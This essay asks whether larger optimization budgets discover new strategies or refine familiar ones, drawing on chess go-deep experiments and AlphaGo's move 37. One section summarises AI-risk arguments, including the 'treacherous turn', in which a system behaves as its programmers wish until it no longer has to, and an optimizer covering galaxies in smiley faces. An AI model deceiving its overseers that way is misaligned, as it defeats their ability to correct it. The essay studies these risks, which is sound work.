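# Does more optimization discover new strategies or refine familiar ones?

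## What counts as a new strategy, and how a larger budget can produce one

Optimization means looking for the option that scores best on some measure, such as the shortest delivery route or the strongest chess move. There are usually too many options to check one by one, so an optimizer examines some of them and uses the results to decide where to look next. Its search budget is the resources it has for doing this. For a chess program, the budget is mostly the number of positions it can examine. For other systems, it may be the number of answers a model generates, the length of training or the size of a neural network.

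Larger budgets usually give better results. A larger search may carry out a familiar strategy more accurately, which is refinement, or it may find a strategy that no smaller search produced. A strategy here is a way of reaching a goal, described coarsely enough that small variations count as the same strategy. For example, a tennis player who learns to serve harder has refined a strategy, while one who starts running to the net behind every serve has adopted a new one.

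Forecasting a large run from small ones requires knowing whether the larger budget will only refine familiar strategies or also produce new ones. If it only refines them, a small run is a fair preview of the large one, though less skilled. If it also produces new strategies, the small run can look fine and still lack the behaviour that will matter most.

### How machines search

Tree search is the classic method for board games. The program lists its possible moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, so the lines of play branch like a tree. Chess programmers measure depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. With about 30 legal moves in each position, four plies give 30^4, or 810,000, lines of play. At the end of each line, the program estimates which side is ahead, then carries the estimates back to the starting position, assuming each side picks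 its best move. A search that stops at ply eight will therefore rate a move as bad if it loses a piece at ply two and wins the game at ply nine. Many programs also start with a prior, which is a probability assigned to each move before searching, and use most of their search budget on moves with a high prior.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. An agent attempts a task and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) it uses to choose actions, so that choices that led to high reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. One complete attempt is called a rollout,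 and training can take millions of them. In games, the agent can play against a copy of itself, which is called self-play.

Tree search uses its budget while making a decision and leaves the program unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning uses it beforehand to change the policy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines a reinforcement learning agent's optimization power as the effective space of policies it can search. A larger network or a more precise sensor can therefore increase optimization power, as can longer training.

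### Two expectations

Much of the argument about what large budgets do comes from people who worry about advanced AI and want to know whether a weak system's good conduct is evidence about a stronger one. *Context disaster*, an entry on Arbital, an explanatory website where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking, compares this inference to sampling from barrels. Samples from one barrel can support statistical guarantees about that barrel, but they support conclusions about a second barrel only to the extent that the two are alike. A weak system and a strong one may differ in exactly the respect that matters.

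The entry's running example is a system with the goal of producing smiles. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its tasks well. Once it controls a few simple robots, it can tickle them. With a better understanding of people, it can give them heroin, and with enough power over matter, it can cover every reachable galaxy in microscopic smiley faces. Its goal and its method of choosing stay the same throughout.

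Arbital also puts this semi-formally. Let V stand for what people value, with 0 as the value of never running the system, and let U be the score that the system maximizes. The system picks the policy with the highest expected U from a narrow set, and that policy's expected V is above 0. When it picks from a wider set in the same way, the chosen policy's expected V is below 0. U is the same in both cases, but the wider set contains a policy with a higher expected U. If the policy with the highest expected U was already in the narrow set, widening the set doesn't change the system's choice. The formalism therefore describes a possibility, without giving how often it occurs.

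When a score U only approximates the true value V, the option with the highest U tends to be one whose value U overestimates. Arbital calls this Goodhart's Curse, and the effect grows with the number of options. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of 100 averages about 2.5 standard deviations, and the largest of a million about 4.9. The entry also describes a separate danger, the "treacherous turn", in which a system that can model its programmers behaves as they wish until it no longer has to. Small trials then mislead for a different reason, because the system chose its behavior to influence its observers.

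Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects more warning. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he concedes that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI optimize as hard as possible. But he expects smaller versions of the problem to appear first. He argues that training selects for impressive performance, so before any system can build molecular machines, there will be systems that did something slightly less impressive. Developers also train continuously as capability rises, so they don't need one great leap from low intelligence to high. He thinks researchers can study even deception of the programmers in advance. *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the same case with an example from family life.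 The writer's two children had just tried to mislead him at hide-and-seek, and did it very badly. The writer argues that most abilities develop slowly, and that people would see deliberate deception by an AI coming from a long way off.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this directly, starting with Yudkowsky's reply to an earlier essay by Christiano. Christiano had written that before an incredibly intelligent AI, "we will probably have a slightly worse AI". Yudkowsky replies that such statements are often true but unhelpful. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical, but earlier nuclear experiments had produced little net power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke the trend in Go performance even though, in his view, it added only a little to existing technology.

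Both men treat these as bets. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, meaning an abrupt transformation of the world by AI. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), citing a recent conversation, says Christiano now puts a slow takeoff at only 40%. In a slow takeoff, world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. This definition concerns economic growth, which is a quite different question from what a chess engine does with an extra hour.

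Christiano observes in the exchange that evolution produces continuous change in the measure it is optimizing but can produce extremely fast change in others. He uses this to explain why humans so outstrip chimpanzees, and why the usefulness of AI, which developers do optimize, should rise smoothly. But his argument for smooth progress applies only to the score a search optimizes, because the search is free to use any method that raises it. The score could rise smoothly while the method changed suddenly, which would be consistent with both men's positions.

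### Four tests of newness

Claims that a machine has found something new rest on several different comparisons, and a single case can pass some and fail others.

The narrowest test counts an option as new if no smaller budget ever preferred it on the same problem. A computer can apply this preference test to thousands of positions without a human judge. But the test ignores importance, so a search that switches between two equivalent pawn moves counts as finding something new. The result also depends on which smaller budgets were run.

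A change in the kind of behaviour is closer to what most people mean by a new strategy. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. More training might refine its behaviour, so that it puts things away faster, or change the kind of behaviour, so that it starts hiding things under tables. When such a change happens sharply as a budget passes some threshold, researchers call it a phase transition, a term borrowed from physics without implying any physical theory. Whether behaviour has changed in kind depends on how coarsely it is described. If the description is "removes clutter from view", putting things away and hiding them under tables count as the same behaviour.

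The other two comparisons are with people. One is human precedent, or whether anyone has used the strategy before. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat champion players with aggressive overbets (bets larger than the pot), which Dharna and colleagues say were not part of top-level play at the time. Whether the overbets pass this test depends on whether they are compared with what champions did or with what anyone had ever tried. The last test is expert surprise. The best-known example is a move AlphaGo made in 2016, which broke with convention so badly that some Go players suspected the operator had made a mistake.

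AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned Go by self-play, shows how these tests can disagree within one training run. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, the DeepMind researcher David Silver describes how the program learned joseki, the standard patterns of play in the corners of the board. Over 40 days of training, it discovered the joseki that humans play, which had taken people thousands of years to develop. Each was new compared with the program's own earlier play, and some might never have appeared with a 20-day budget, but none was new compared with human play. The program then dropped some of them in favour of patterns that people had not known, which pass the precedent test as well. Professionals now study and play those patterns, so they would fail that test if a program discovered them today.

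Dharna and colleagues conclude from episodes like this that reinforcement learning can create new knowledge as well as reproduce known play efficiently. The evidence supports them on precedent and surprise, but it is weaker on the effect of budgets. They gathered their anecdotes because the behaviour was surprising, so the collection cannot show how often surprises happen. Comparing a program with human experts also doesn't show what the same program would have done with a tenth of the computation. Only the preference test and the test of kind, applied across budgets, can measure the effect of a larger budget.

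### A rare option turns up

One way for a larger budget to produce something new is plain luck, given enough tries. Suppose a search draws options at random, and a draw has probability p of producing some unusual one. A single draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the chance p that a single try produces the unusual option is 1 in 100,000. The chance of finding it at least once is then about 1% with 1,000 tries, about 9.5% with 10,000, and about 63% with 100,000. Reaching 99% takes about 460,000 tries. The system is the same in every case. If the scoring rule ranks the unusual option above everything else, a search that keeps its best result will return that option once it appears. Under the preference test, this counts as a discovery, even though the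 system could have produced the option from the start.

Small runs give little warning of the option, since about 99 of every hundred runs of 1,000 tries never produce it. Zero occurrences in 1,000 tries also don't show that an option is very rare. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 1,000, and at that rate a run of 100,000 tries would produce about 300 occurrences. Pooling a hundred small runs gives the same 63% chance of finding the option as one large run, but it takes just as many tries.

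Estimating p without waiting for the event can take far less computation. A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, so a researcher who has the unusual answer can calculate how likely the model is to produce exactly that text. This works only for answers that somebody has already thought of.

### Two plans change places

In the next mechanism, both options are available from the start, and a gradual improvement reverses their order without any luck. Suppose a safe plan scores 10, while a 20-step plan scores 12 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, the 20-step plan's expected score is 12 × r^20, which exceeds 10 once r passes (10/12)^(1/20), or about 99.1%.

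| Reliability per step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed | Expected score of the long plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 1.5 | safe |
| 95% | 36% | 4.3 | safe |
| 98% | 67% | 8.0 | safe |
| 99% | 82% | 9.8 | safe |
| 99.5% | 90% | 10.9 | long |
| 99.9% | 98% | 11.8 | long |

An agent that always takes the better plan behaves identically at 90% and at 99%, even though its error rate has fallen by a factor of ten. At 99.5% it always takes the long plan instead. The expected score stays at 10 up to the crossing and then climbs gradually, so a chart of performance would show only a slight bend where the strategy changed completely. If the long plan damaged something the designers cared about but the score left out, the loss would come all at once. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* describes catastrophic risk from AI similarly, suggesting that capability may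 grow by the same amount every month while the danger stays flat for a long time and then rises.

Behaviour at small budgets gives no sign of the flip, but the expected score of the rejected plan does. It rises from 4.3 to 8.0 to 9.8, so anyone tracking it could guess what came next, though they would have to know which rejected plan to track. Randomness in the agent's choices also makes the flip easier to foresee, and many agents do choose with some randomness during training. Suppose the odds in favour of the better plan are e^d to 1, where d is its lead in expected score. The agent then tries the long plan about once in 300 choices at 95% reliability, in 12% of choices at 98%, and in 45% at 99%. The change is now gradual, and someone who watched enough choices would see the long plan well before it took over.

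This arithmetic also explains part of a dispute about language models, some of whose abilities seemed to appear abruptly as the models grew. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes how Schaeffer and colleagues traced such jumps to metrics that scored smaller models too harshly. The jumps disappeared under fairer metrics. The second column of the table is a harsh metric of this sort. It gives no credit for 19 correct steps out of 20, so an improvement from 90% to 99% per step raises the score from 12% to 82%. Partial credit would remove that apparent jump in ability. The switch from one plan to the other would remain, because the agent really does act differently, but a fair metric of the underlying skill would make the switch much easier to predict.

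### Partial results accumulate

Some strategies have so many parts that no realistic number of random tries would find them. Suppose a strategy needs five components, and a random try has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one right. If only the complete set is rewarded, the search must get all five right in the same try, which happens about once in 100^5, or 10^10, tries. If each component is rewarded separately and the search keeps it once found, each takes about 100 tries on average, and all five take about 500. Rewarding the components separately therefore cuts the number of tries by a factor of 20 million.

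Silver explains the Go programs this way. Self-play constantly tries variations and keeps what works against its current opponent. According to Dharna and colleagues, millions of these "micro discoveries" add up to ideas that no single step contained.

This saving depends on each component raising the reward on its own, however. If two of the five components raise it only when both are present, finding that pair takes about 10,000 tries, and the total goes from 500 to about 10,300. How much a larger budget can build this way therefore depends on whether every step is rewarded, though a large search may get past an unrewarded step that would stop a small one.

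Of the three mechanisms, this is the easiest to forecast. A search that stops after 300 tries will visibly hold three of the five components on average, and a series of runs at increasing budgets would show the components appearing one after another. It is harder to predict from the components what the complete strategy will do. Yudkowsky argues in Yudkowsky and Christiano that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. The worked example is built so that each component earns something, which makes progress visible, but it doesn't limit how much more the fifth component adds than the fourth.

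Real training often mixes the mechanisms. A reinforcement learning agent may have to produce a behaviour by chance before any reward can strengthen it. Suppose the behaviour starts at 1 in 100,000 rollouts and each success doubles its frequency. The first success takes about 100,000 rollouts, the next 50,000, then 25,000, and the whole climb to near certainty takes about 200,000. For roughly 99% of that time the behaviour is rarer than 1 in 700 rollouts, and in the last 1% it rises to almost every rollout. An observer who sampled a hundred rollouts now and then would most likely not see the behaviour until the climb was nearly over, although a log of every rollout would contain the first example halfway through.

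## Chess engines: how often deeper search finds a move never preferred before

A chess program, or engine, can record every change in its preferred move as it searches longer. Most engines use iterative deepening, which means they search a position to one ply, then start again and search to two, then three, until time runs out. Each pass, called an iteration, ends with a best move, so one long search also shows which move every shorter search would have chosen. Repeating the shallower searches adds little time because each extra ply multiplies the work. If each ply tripled the work, all the earlier iterations together would take about half as long as the last one.

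In 1997 the computer chess researchers Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn used this log to measure how often one more ply changes an engine's choice. They ran Hyatt's program Crafty on 347 positions from real games, to a depth of 14 plies. Heinz (1999) removed duplicates and repeated the experiment on the remaining 343 positions with his own program, DarkThought. Researchers call these studies go-deep experiments.

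A best change happens at depth i when B(i), the best move after iteration i, differs from B(i − 1). Heinz also recorded whether and when the new move had been best before. A "fresh best" differs from the best move of every earlier iteration, which is the preference test from the previous section applied one ply at a time. An "(I − 2) best" is a return to the best move from two iterations earlier. Engines often alternate like this between odd and even depths when several moves have nearly equal scores.

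Heinz's *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* (1999) covers 130 positions from move 35 onwards, mostly endgames. At depth 14, DarkThought's best move changed in 17 of them, or 13.1%. Two of the changes returned to the move preferred at depth 12, three to the one preferred at depth 11, and five to a move last preferred at depth 10 or earlier. The other seven were fresh, meaning DarkThought had not preferred the move at any shallower depth. Fresh moves made up 41% of the changes but occurred in only 5.4% of the positions.

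*Experimental Results for the Middlegame Positions* and *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions* supply the counts for the other 213 positions. Adding the three sets together gives these rates, as shares of all 343 positions:

| Depth | DarkThought, best change | DarkThought, fresh best | Crafty, best change | Crafty, fresh best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.4% | 16.6% | 30.3% | 18.1% |
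| 8 | 25.1% | 12.5% | 22.4% | 8.5% |
| 11 | 17.5% | 5.5% | 16.6% | 8.7% |
| 14 | 13.7% | 4.7% | 15.5% | 6.1% |

From 11 to 14 plies, both programs changed their best move in about 16% of searches on average. Heinz reports that 30 to 50% of the new best moves, regardless of depth, were moves the program had never preferred in a shallower search, a finding he calls astonishing.

Rates per ply make the effect of a larger search budget look small. Deepening the search from 10 plies to 14 produced 83 fresh best moves for DarkThought and 91 for Crafty, or about one for every four positions. Some positions may have produced more than one, and a fresh best move can be replaced at the next depth.

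### Does the supply run out?

Heinz found no conclusive sign that changes of best move were tapering off at high depths. When he later ran DarkThought to 16 plies, its best-change rate was still about 15% (Heinz 2000, *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*). Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty to 20 plies on positions from the earlier experiments and to 18 plies on 4,500 opening positions. He found, however, that the chance of a new best move falls exponentially with depth, so each extra ply multiplies it by roughly the same factor below one. The chance fell faster for positions closer to the end of the game.

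The two results conflict less than they seem to, because 343 positions are too few to show a slow decline. DarkThought's 13.7% at depth 14 is based on 47 changes and has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. If the true rate fell by 6% of its value with each ply, it would drop from 16% to about 13% between depths 11 and 14. That is a difference of nine or ten positions, which chance could easily hide.

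Guid and Bratko (2007) used more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. Guid (2010) updates the study in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, with searches from 2 to 12 plies. In the 18,038 positions that Crafty scored between level and one pawn ahead, the share in which its best move differed from the one at the previous depth fell at every step, from 36.0% at depth 3 to 23.2% at depth 12. The share of those changes that were fresh, meaning Crafty had not preferred the new move at any shallower depth, also fell. Multiplying the two shares gives fresh best moves in 25.8% of positions at depth 4, 12.8% at depth 8 and 7.5% at depth 12.

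Over the last four plies, the fresh-best rate fell by about an eighth per ply. If that pace continued, the rate would be about 2.5% at depth 20. A search that deep would need about 6,600 times the computation of a 12-ply search if each ply tripled the work. If the decline continued at the same pace indefinitely, the small rates at each later ply would still add up to roughly 50 more fresh best moves per 100 positions beyond depth 12, though finding them would take more and more computation.

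Guid also shows that the rate depends on how close the game is. At depth 12, Crafty changed its choice in 23.2% of the nearly level positions but in only 17.9% of positions with a lead of two pawns or more. The rate also depends on the evaluation function, the part of the engine that estimates who is ahead at the end of each line. Guid compared four programs on the same positions, from Crafty, the weakest, to Rybka 3, the strongest, and the stronger the program, the less often its choice changed. A good evaluation function probably lets a program find at a shallow depth some of what a weaker program needs extra plies to find.

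But a low rate of change doesn't prove that a program plays well. Guid gives the example of a program that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order. Its choice would never change with depth, and it would play terribly.

The phase of the game matters less. Among roughly level positions, Guid found a lower rate after move 50 but no clear pattern before that. The choice of test positions also has a large effect. Crafty's best-change rate at depth 12 was 17% on the 343 positions and 23% on Guid's nearly level ones, although he used a later version of the program. Forecasting the rate for a new set of positions would require a sample from that set.

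### What an extra ply is worth

In 1985, Newborn hypothesized that the rating gained from searching one more ply is proportional to the best-change rate. If one ply adds 100 rating points and the rate then falls from 20% to 16%, the next ply should add 80. Heinz objected that a program could switch back and forth between a few good moves forever without playing any better, and he proposed fresh best moves as a more meaningful indicator.

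Self-play measures strength directly, since an engine can play a copy of itself that searches one ply less. In 1982 Ken Thompson ran such matches with his chess machine Belle and found no diminishing returns at any depth up to 8 plies. But each match had only 20 games, and Heinz estimated that a reliable test needs at least 1,000. Heinz then ran 14,650 games between copies of Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine of the time.

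The copy searching 7 plies scored 72.5% against the one searching 6, a lead of 169 Elo rating points. At 12 plies against 11, the score was 61.9% and the lead 84 points. The deeper copy lost about 11% of its games throughout, but its wins fell from 55% to 36% of games while draws rose from 36% to 52%.

These figures allow a rough check of Heinz's objection to Newborn. Between depths 7 and 12, the value of an extra ply to Fritz halved. Over the same depths in Guid's nearly level positions, Crafty's best-change rate fell by only a quarter, while its fresh-best rate halved. Rybka's best-change rate fell by a fifth and its fresh-best rate by nearly half. The decline in the fresh-best rate is therefore much closer to the decline in the value of an extra ply than the decline in the best-change rate is. The comparison combines different programs and positions, so the close match may be partly luck.

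### Moves that look bad at first

Fresh best moves, which no shallower search preferred, come closest to a new strategy when a small search rejects them and a large search strongly favours them. In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) studied 820 moves that users of the chess site Lichess had marked as brilliant. They analysed each move with Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a neural network trained by self-play, at five search budgets from 10 to 100,000 nodes (positions in the search tree).

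With 10 nodes, the brilliant moves tended to have lower estimated winning chances than other annotated moves, but their estimates rose above the others as the budget grew. The ranking changed in the same way in the previous section's example of a safe plan and a long one, but here the moves come from real games. The researchers also ran the searches with Maia, a network trained to imitate human players of moderate strength. Maia rated the brilliant moves very low with 10 nodes, and even its larger searches gave them much lower winning chances than Leela did. The budget needed to recognize a good move therefore depends on the knowledge the search starts with.

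Zaidi and Guerzhoy then trained classifiers to pick out the brilliant moves, where guessing would be right half the time. A simple classifier reached 61% accuracy using winning chances from only the largest searches, and 68% when it also had estimates from the smaller ones. Their best classifier, which used many more features of the search trees, reached 79%. So the way a move's score changes with search budget provides information that its final score doesn't. But the labels only reflect which moves Lichess users admired, and don't show how often such moves occur.

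Google DeepMind's work on chess puzzles comes closer to giving a frequency. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, looked for positions with one clearly best move that Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, finds late. They first required a large gap between the best and second-best moves, comparable to the difference between a level game and a lead of about three pawns. Then they scored how counter-intuitive the solution was, mainly by its critical depth, the depth at which Stockfish first finds it. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, write the score as

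0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × v/9,

where d is the critical depth and v is the value of any piece the move captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. A position qualifies if its score is above 0.1. A move that captures nothing must therefore appear at depth 7 or later, and one that takes a queen at depth 13 or later. On 41 hand-picked test positions, Feng and colleagues found that the score was much better at ranking the counter-intuitive ones first than the size of the gap alone.

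Such positions are rare in ordinary play. Of a million positions from Lichess games, 4.3% had one clearly best move, and only 0.71% of those also passed the depth test, which leaves about 3 positions in 10,000. When one move is far better than the rest, Stockfish nearly always finds it early. This suggests that many of the fresh best moves in the go-deep experiments replaced moves of similar value, although Stockfish is also much stronger than the programs in those experiments.

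### Neural-network engines

The go-deep programs relied on evaluation rules written by people, whereas today's strongest engines use neural networks. Returns from more search still diminish in recent measurements. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network that plays at 1,658 Elo when it chooses moves from its policy without any search, and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added 137 of the 1,593 points gained. With that advantage, the larger search would still score about 69% against the smaller one.

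More search can also change an engine's style. Leela has versions for odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), these versions improve with more search only up to about 800 nodes per move when playing without a queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond that, they begin to play like the strongest engines for normal chess, which are weaker at odds chess. A likely reason is that a deep search assumes the opponent will reply well, while a player who starts a queen down needs the opponent to make mistakes.

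The kind of behaviour changes as well as the preferred move, and the engine does worse at this task. Tests at 100, 200, 400 and 800 nodes would have shown steady improvement at queen odds and given little reason to expect a reversal. The modified search in *Search-contempt* keeps improving with larger budgets, so the limit came from the original search method rather than the network.

### Limits of the fresh-best measure

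Like any preference test, the fresh-best measure counts trivial switches as new. It also misses new plans when the chosen move stays the same. For example, an engine may first choose a knight move to defend a pawn, then keep it after a deeper search because it prepares a sacrifice.

Late discovery can also be misleading. Feng and colleagues trained a model to generate puzzles with a high counter-intuitiveness score, but it sometimes exploited weaknesses in the engine. For example, it gave the defender a series of meaningless checks, which made the position harder for the engine without making the idea deeper. Feng and colleagues therefore treat human experts as the final judges of creativity.

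It is difficult to separate new ideas from trivial switches between moves automatically, because an engine outputs a move and a score but no explanation. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tests whether language models can supply one. The model names the chess ideas that separate one move from an alternative, and the paper checks whether those ideas also distinguish good from bad positions in continuations the model has not seen. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% when asked directly and 29.6% with the paper's own method. That method is not designed to recover the engine's internal reasoning.

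### Predicting the rate and predicting the move

Shallow searches predict fairly well how often deeper ones will change an engine's choice. Guid's results up to depth 10 would have been enough to estimate the rates at depths 11 and 12 quite accurately. But knowing that 5% of positions will produce a best move the engine never preferred before doesn't identify those positions or the moves. Knowing that a position is level, or that it comes from the middlegame, helps only modestly in predicting whether it will produce one.

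*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found the same contrast in a modern engine. It used Stockfish 17.1 to evaluate the 960 possible starting arrangements in Chess960, a variant of chess, at different search depths. The overall statistics were robust, but the extreme cases changed with depth. At depth 10, one arrangement appeared to give an advantage of 5.89 pawns. None of the top three at that depth stayed in the top three at depth 20 or beyond, and the top group was still changing between depths 30 and 40.

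Sometimes an engine's log contains evidence that its preferred move is wrong, even when the engine never finds the better one. Guid describes a position in which White can take the black queen with a knight. Every leading program of the time chose the capture, but Black recaptures with a pawn and gets a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break. White wins by leaving the queen alone, bringing the king forward and taking a weak pawn instead. In winning positions, an engine's evaluation normally keeps rising with depth, because the deeper search covers more of the progress towards the win. When Guid ran Rybka on 20 known fortresses, at depths from 2 to 20 plies, the evaluations stopped rising. An evaluation that stops rising can therefore show that the preferred plan isn't making progress, although it doesn't show which plan would work.

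## Go programs: move 37, and an attack that self-play missed

A chess engine can keep misjudging a fortress position however long it searches. Go programs have blind spots of this kind too, but one Go program also played move 37, the most famous example of a machine's move that no expert expected. A neural network directs the search in these Go programs, so what a larger search finds depends heavily on what the network has learned.

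In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The first move has 361 options, compared with 20 in chess, so a program needs good guidance about which moves to examine.

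### How the search chooses a move

AlphaGo gets this guidance from two neural networks. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, an online history of the project, the policy network selects moves and the value network predicts the winner. The probability that the policy network assigns to a move is called the move's prior.

Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. The program starts from the current position and follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. It estimates the chance of winning from there, adds the estimate to the running average for every move on the path, and returns to the current position to start again. Each pass counts as one visit to every move on its path, and the search budget is the number of visits.

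A formula decides which move is most promising at each step. In the version that Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give for programs of this type, the program follows the move with the highest value of

V + α × P × √N / (1 + n),

where V is the move's average estimate so far, P is its prior, n is the number of visits it has had, and N is the number of visits to all moves in that position. The constant α sets how much the program explores. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side. When the search ends, it normally plays the move with the most visits.

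The second term is a bonus that favors moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as the program visits a move and grows slowly while the program searches other moves. A low prior therefore delays a move without ruling it out.

Suppose a position offers two moves. The familiar one has a prior of 9,999 in 10,000 and gives a 50% chance of winning. The unlikely one has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and gives a 55% chance, but the program assumes 50% until it tries the move. With α set to 1, the familiar move gets roughly the first 10,000 visits. By then the two bonuses are equal, at 0.01, and the program tries the unlikely move. Its higher estimate puts it ahead, and it gets all the visits for a long time.

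| Search budget | Visits to familiar move | Visits to unlikely move | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | familiar |
| 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | familiar |
| 25,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | unlikely |

In a log of this search, the unlikely move would appear at about 20,000 visits as a new best move, one that was not the choice of any smaller search. If its prior had been one in four, the program would have tried it within the first five visits.

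The outcome also depends on the first estimate. If the value network initially gives the unlikely move 45%, the program doesn't look at it again until it has made just over a million visits. Some programs, including KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, also mark down every move they haven't tried. In the example, a deduction of five percentage points would delay the first look from 10,000 visits to about 270,000.

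### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. In the second game it left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played move 37 on the right-hand side. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. According to a Wired report quoted in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016), the commentators couldn't begin to evaluate it. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, called it "not a human move". Lee took about 15 minutes to reply.

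Accounts of the game often give the move odds of one in ten thousand, a figure that comes from DeepMind. In Google's account of the match, published that March, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human", based on the company's data. Google DeepMind's history of the project now gives the odds of the move "being used", which could suggest that AlphaGo was unlikely to play it. The match report in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* supports Hassabis's wording, saying that AlphaGo rated the move as good but as one no human would play.

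The probability therefore describes human play. It is almost certainly an estimate from the policy network, which DeepMind trained to predict human experts' moves. Nobody could have counted how often people chose the move in that position, because two games almost never share the same whole-board position by move 37.

In AlphaGo's search, the move had to overcome this human-like prior. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) argues that the move's estimated value must have been very high, and that the value network must have learned this from self-play. Another training run might never have explored such moves, and the same search could then have passed over this one. AlphaGo probably had time for a large enough search. DeepMind hasn't reported how many visits AlphaGo made per second, but Wang and colleagues cite a rate of 16,000 for AlphaZero, one of its successors. At that rate,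 the 20,000 visits in the example would take about 1.25 seconds.

Odds of one in ten thousand are also less extraordinary than they sound. Suppose 200 of the legal moves in a typical position each have that chance. A human would then choose one of them about 2% of the time, or about twice in a game where each player makes 100 moves. Most of these moves would be mistakes, so good moves this unlikely are rarer. Lee played one himself two games later. Google gives the same odds for his move 78, which led to his only win of the match.

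The case for novelty rests on where AlphaGo placed the stone. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says players learn from a young age to use a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo used it on the fifth, which lets the opponent take a wider strip of territory along the side. Players had traditionally considered that territory worth more than the influence gained in the centre. Silver calls the idea "not in the domain of human knowledge of the game", though he adds that players now find it reasonable.

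On the other hand, every professional already knew the shoulder hit, and AlphaGo played it one line away from its usual position. Wired conceded in its report that the move might have made sense in another situation. Stronger programs since then rate it as good but roughly equal to several alternatives, and their estimate of who was winning hardly changes after the move. A recent KataGo network gives it a prior of about 25%, so a program using that network would consider it almost immediately.

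As a shoulder hit that pressed the opponent down, move 37 refined a familiar strategy, but it broke with professional practice by giving up a wide strip of the side for the centre. It clearly passes the test of expert surprise, but we would need AlphaGo's log to know whether a smaller search would have chosen a different move. The later ratings also make it hard to credit the win to the move alone, although the British Go Association's report calls it the apparent turning point. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) still credits the move with demonstrating the potential of AI.

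The experts couldn't tell from surprise alone whether a move was good. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an early move that looked like a mistake, but Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that it might have been a creative and effective new move.

### How a discovery becomes a habit

AlphaGo's prior came from human games, but later programs learn theirs from their own searches. KataGo, as Wang and colleagues describe it, plays itself, using tree search to choose each move. Training then adjusts the policy network to imitate the results of those searches, and the value network to predict who won. A move that search favors despite a low prior therefore starts the next search with a higher one. In the example of the two moves, the first discovery takes 20,000 visits, but a handful is enough once the prior reaches one in four.

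AlphaGo Zero used this cycle, with no human games, to rediscover human joseki (standard corner sequences) and later replace some of them. In Silver's example, the program found a different continuation for the knight's move pincer, a standard way of attacking a corner stone from the side.

The order of these events matters for forecasting. Someone who compared the program with human players while it was rediscovering the joseki would have seen their play becoming more alike, and might have expected the program to settle on human patterns and play them more accurately. Instead, it moved away from those patterns with more training. Silver's account doesn't give the day each pattern appeared or disappeared, so we can't tell from it how abrupt the changes were, but it does show that agreement with expert play can be a temporary stage in training. In *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), Lee Sedol describes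 Go players around the world since using AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies.

### A problem that ordinary training left unsolved

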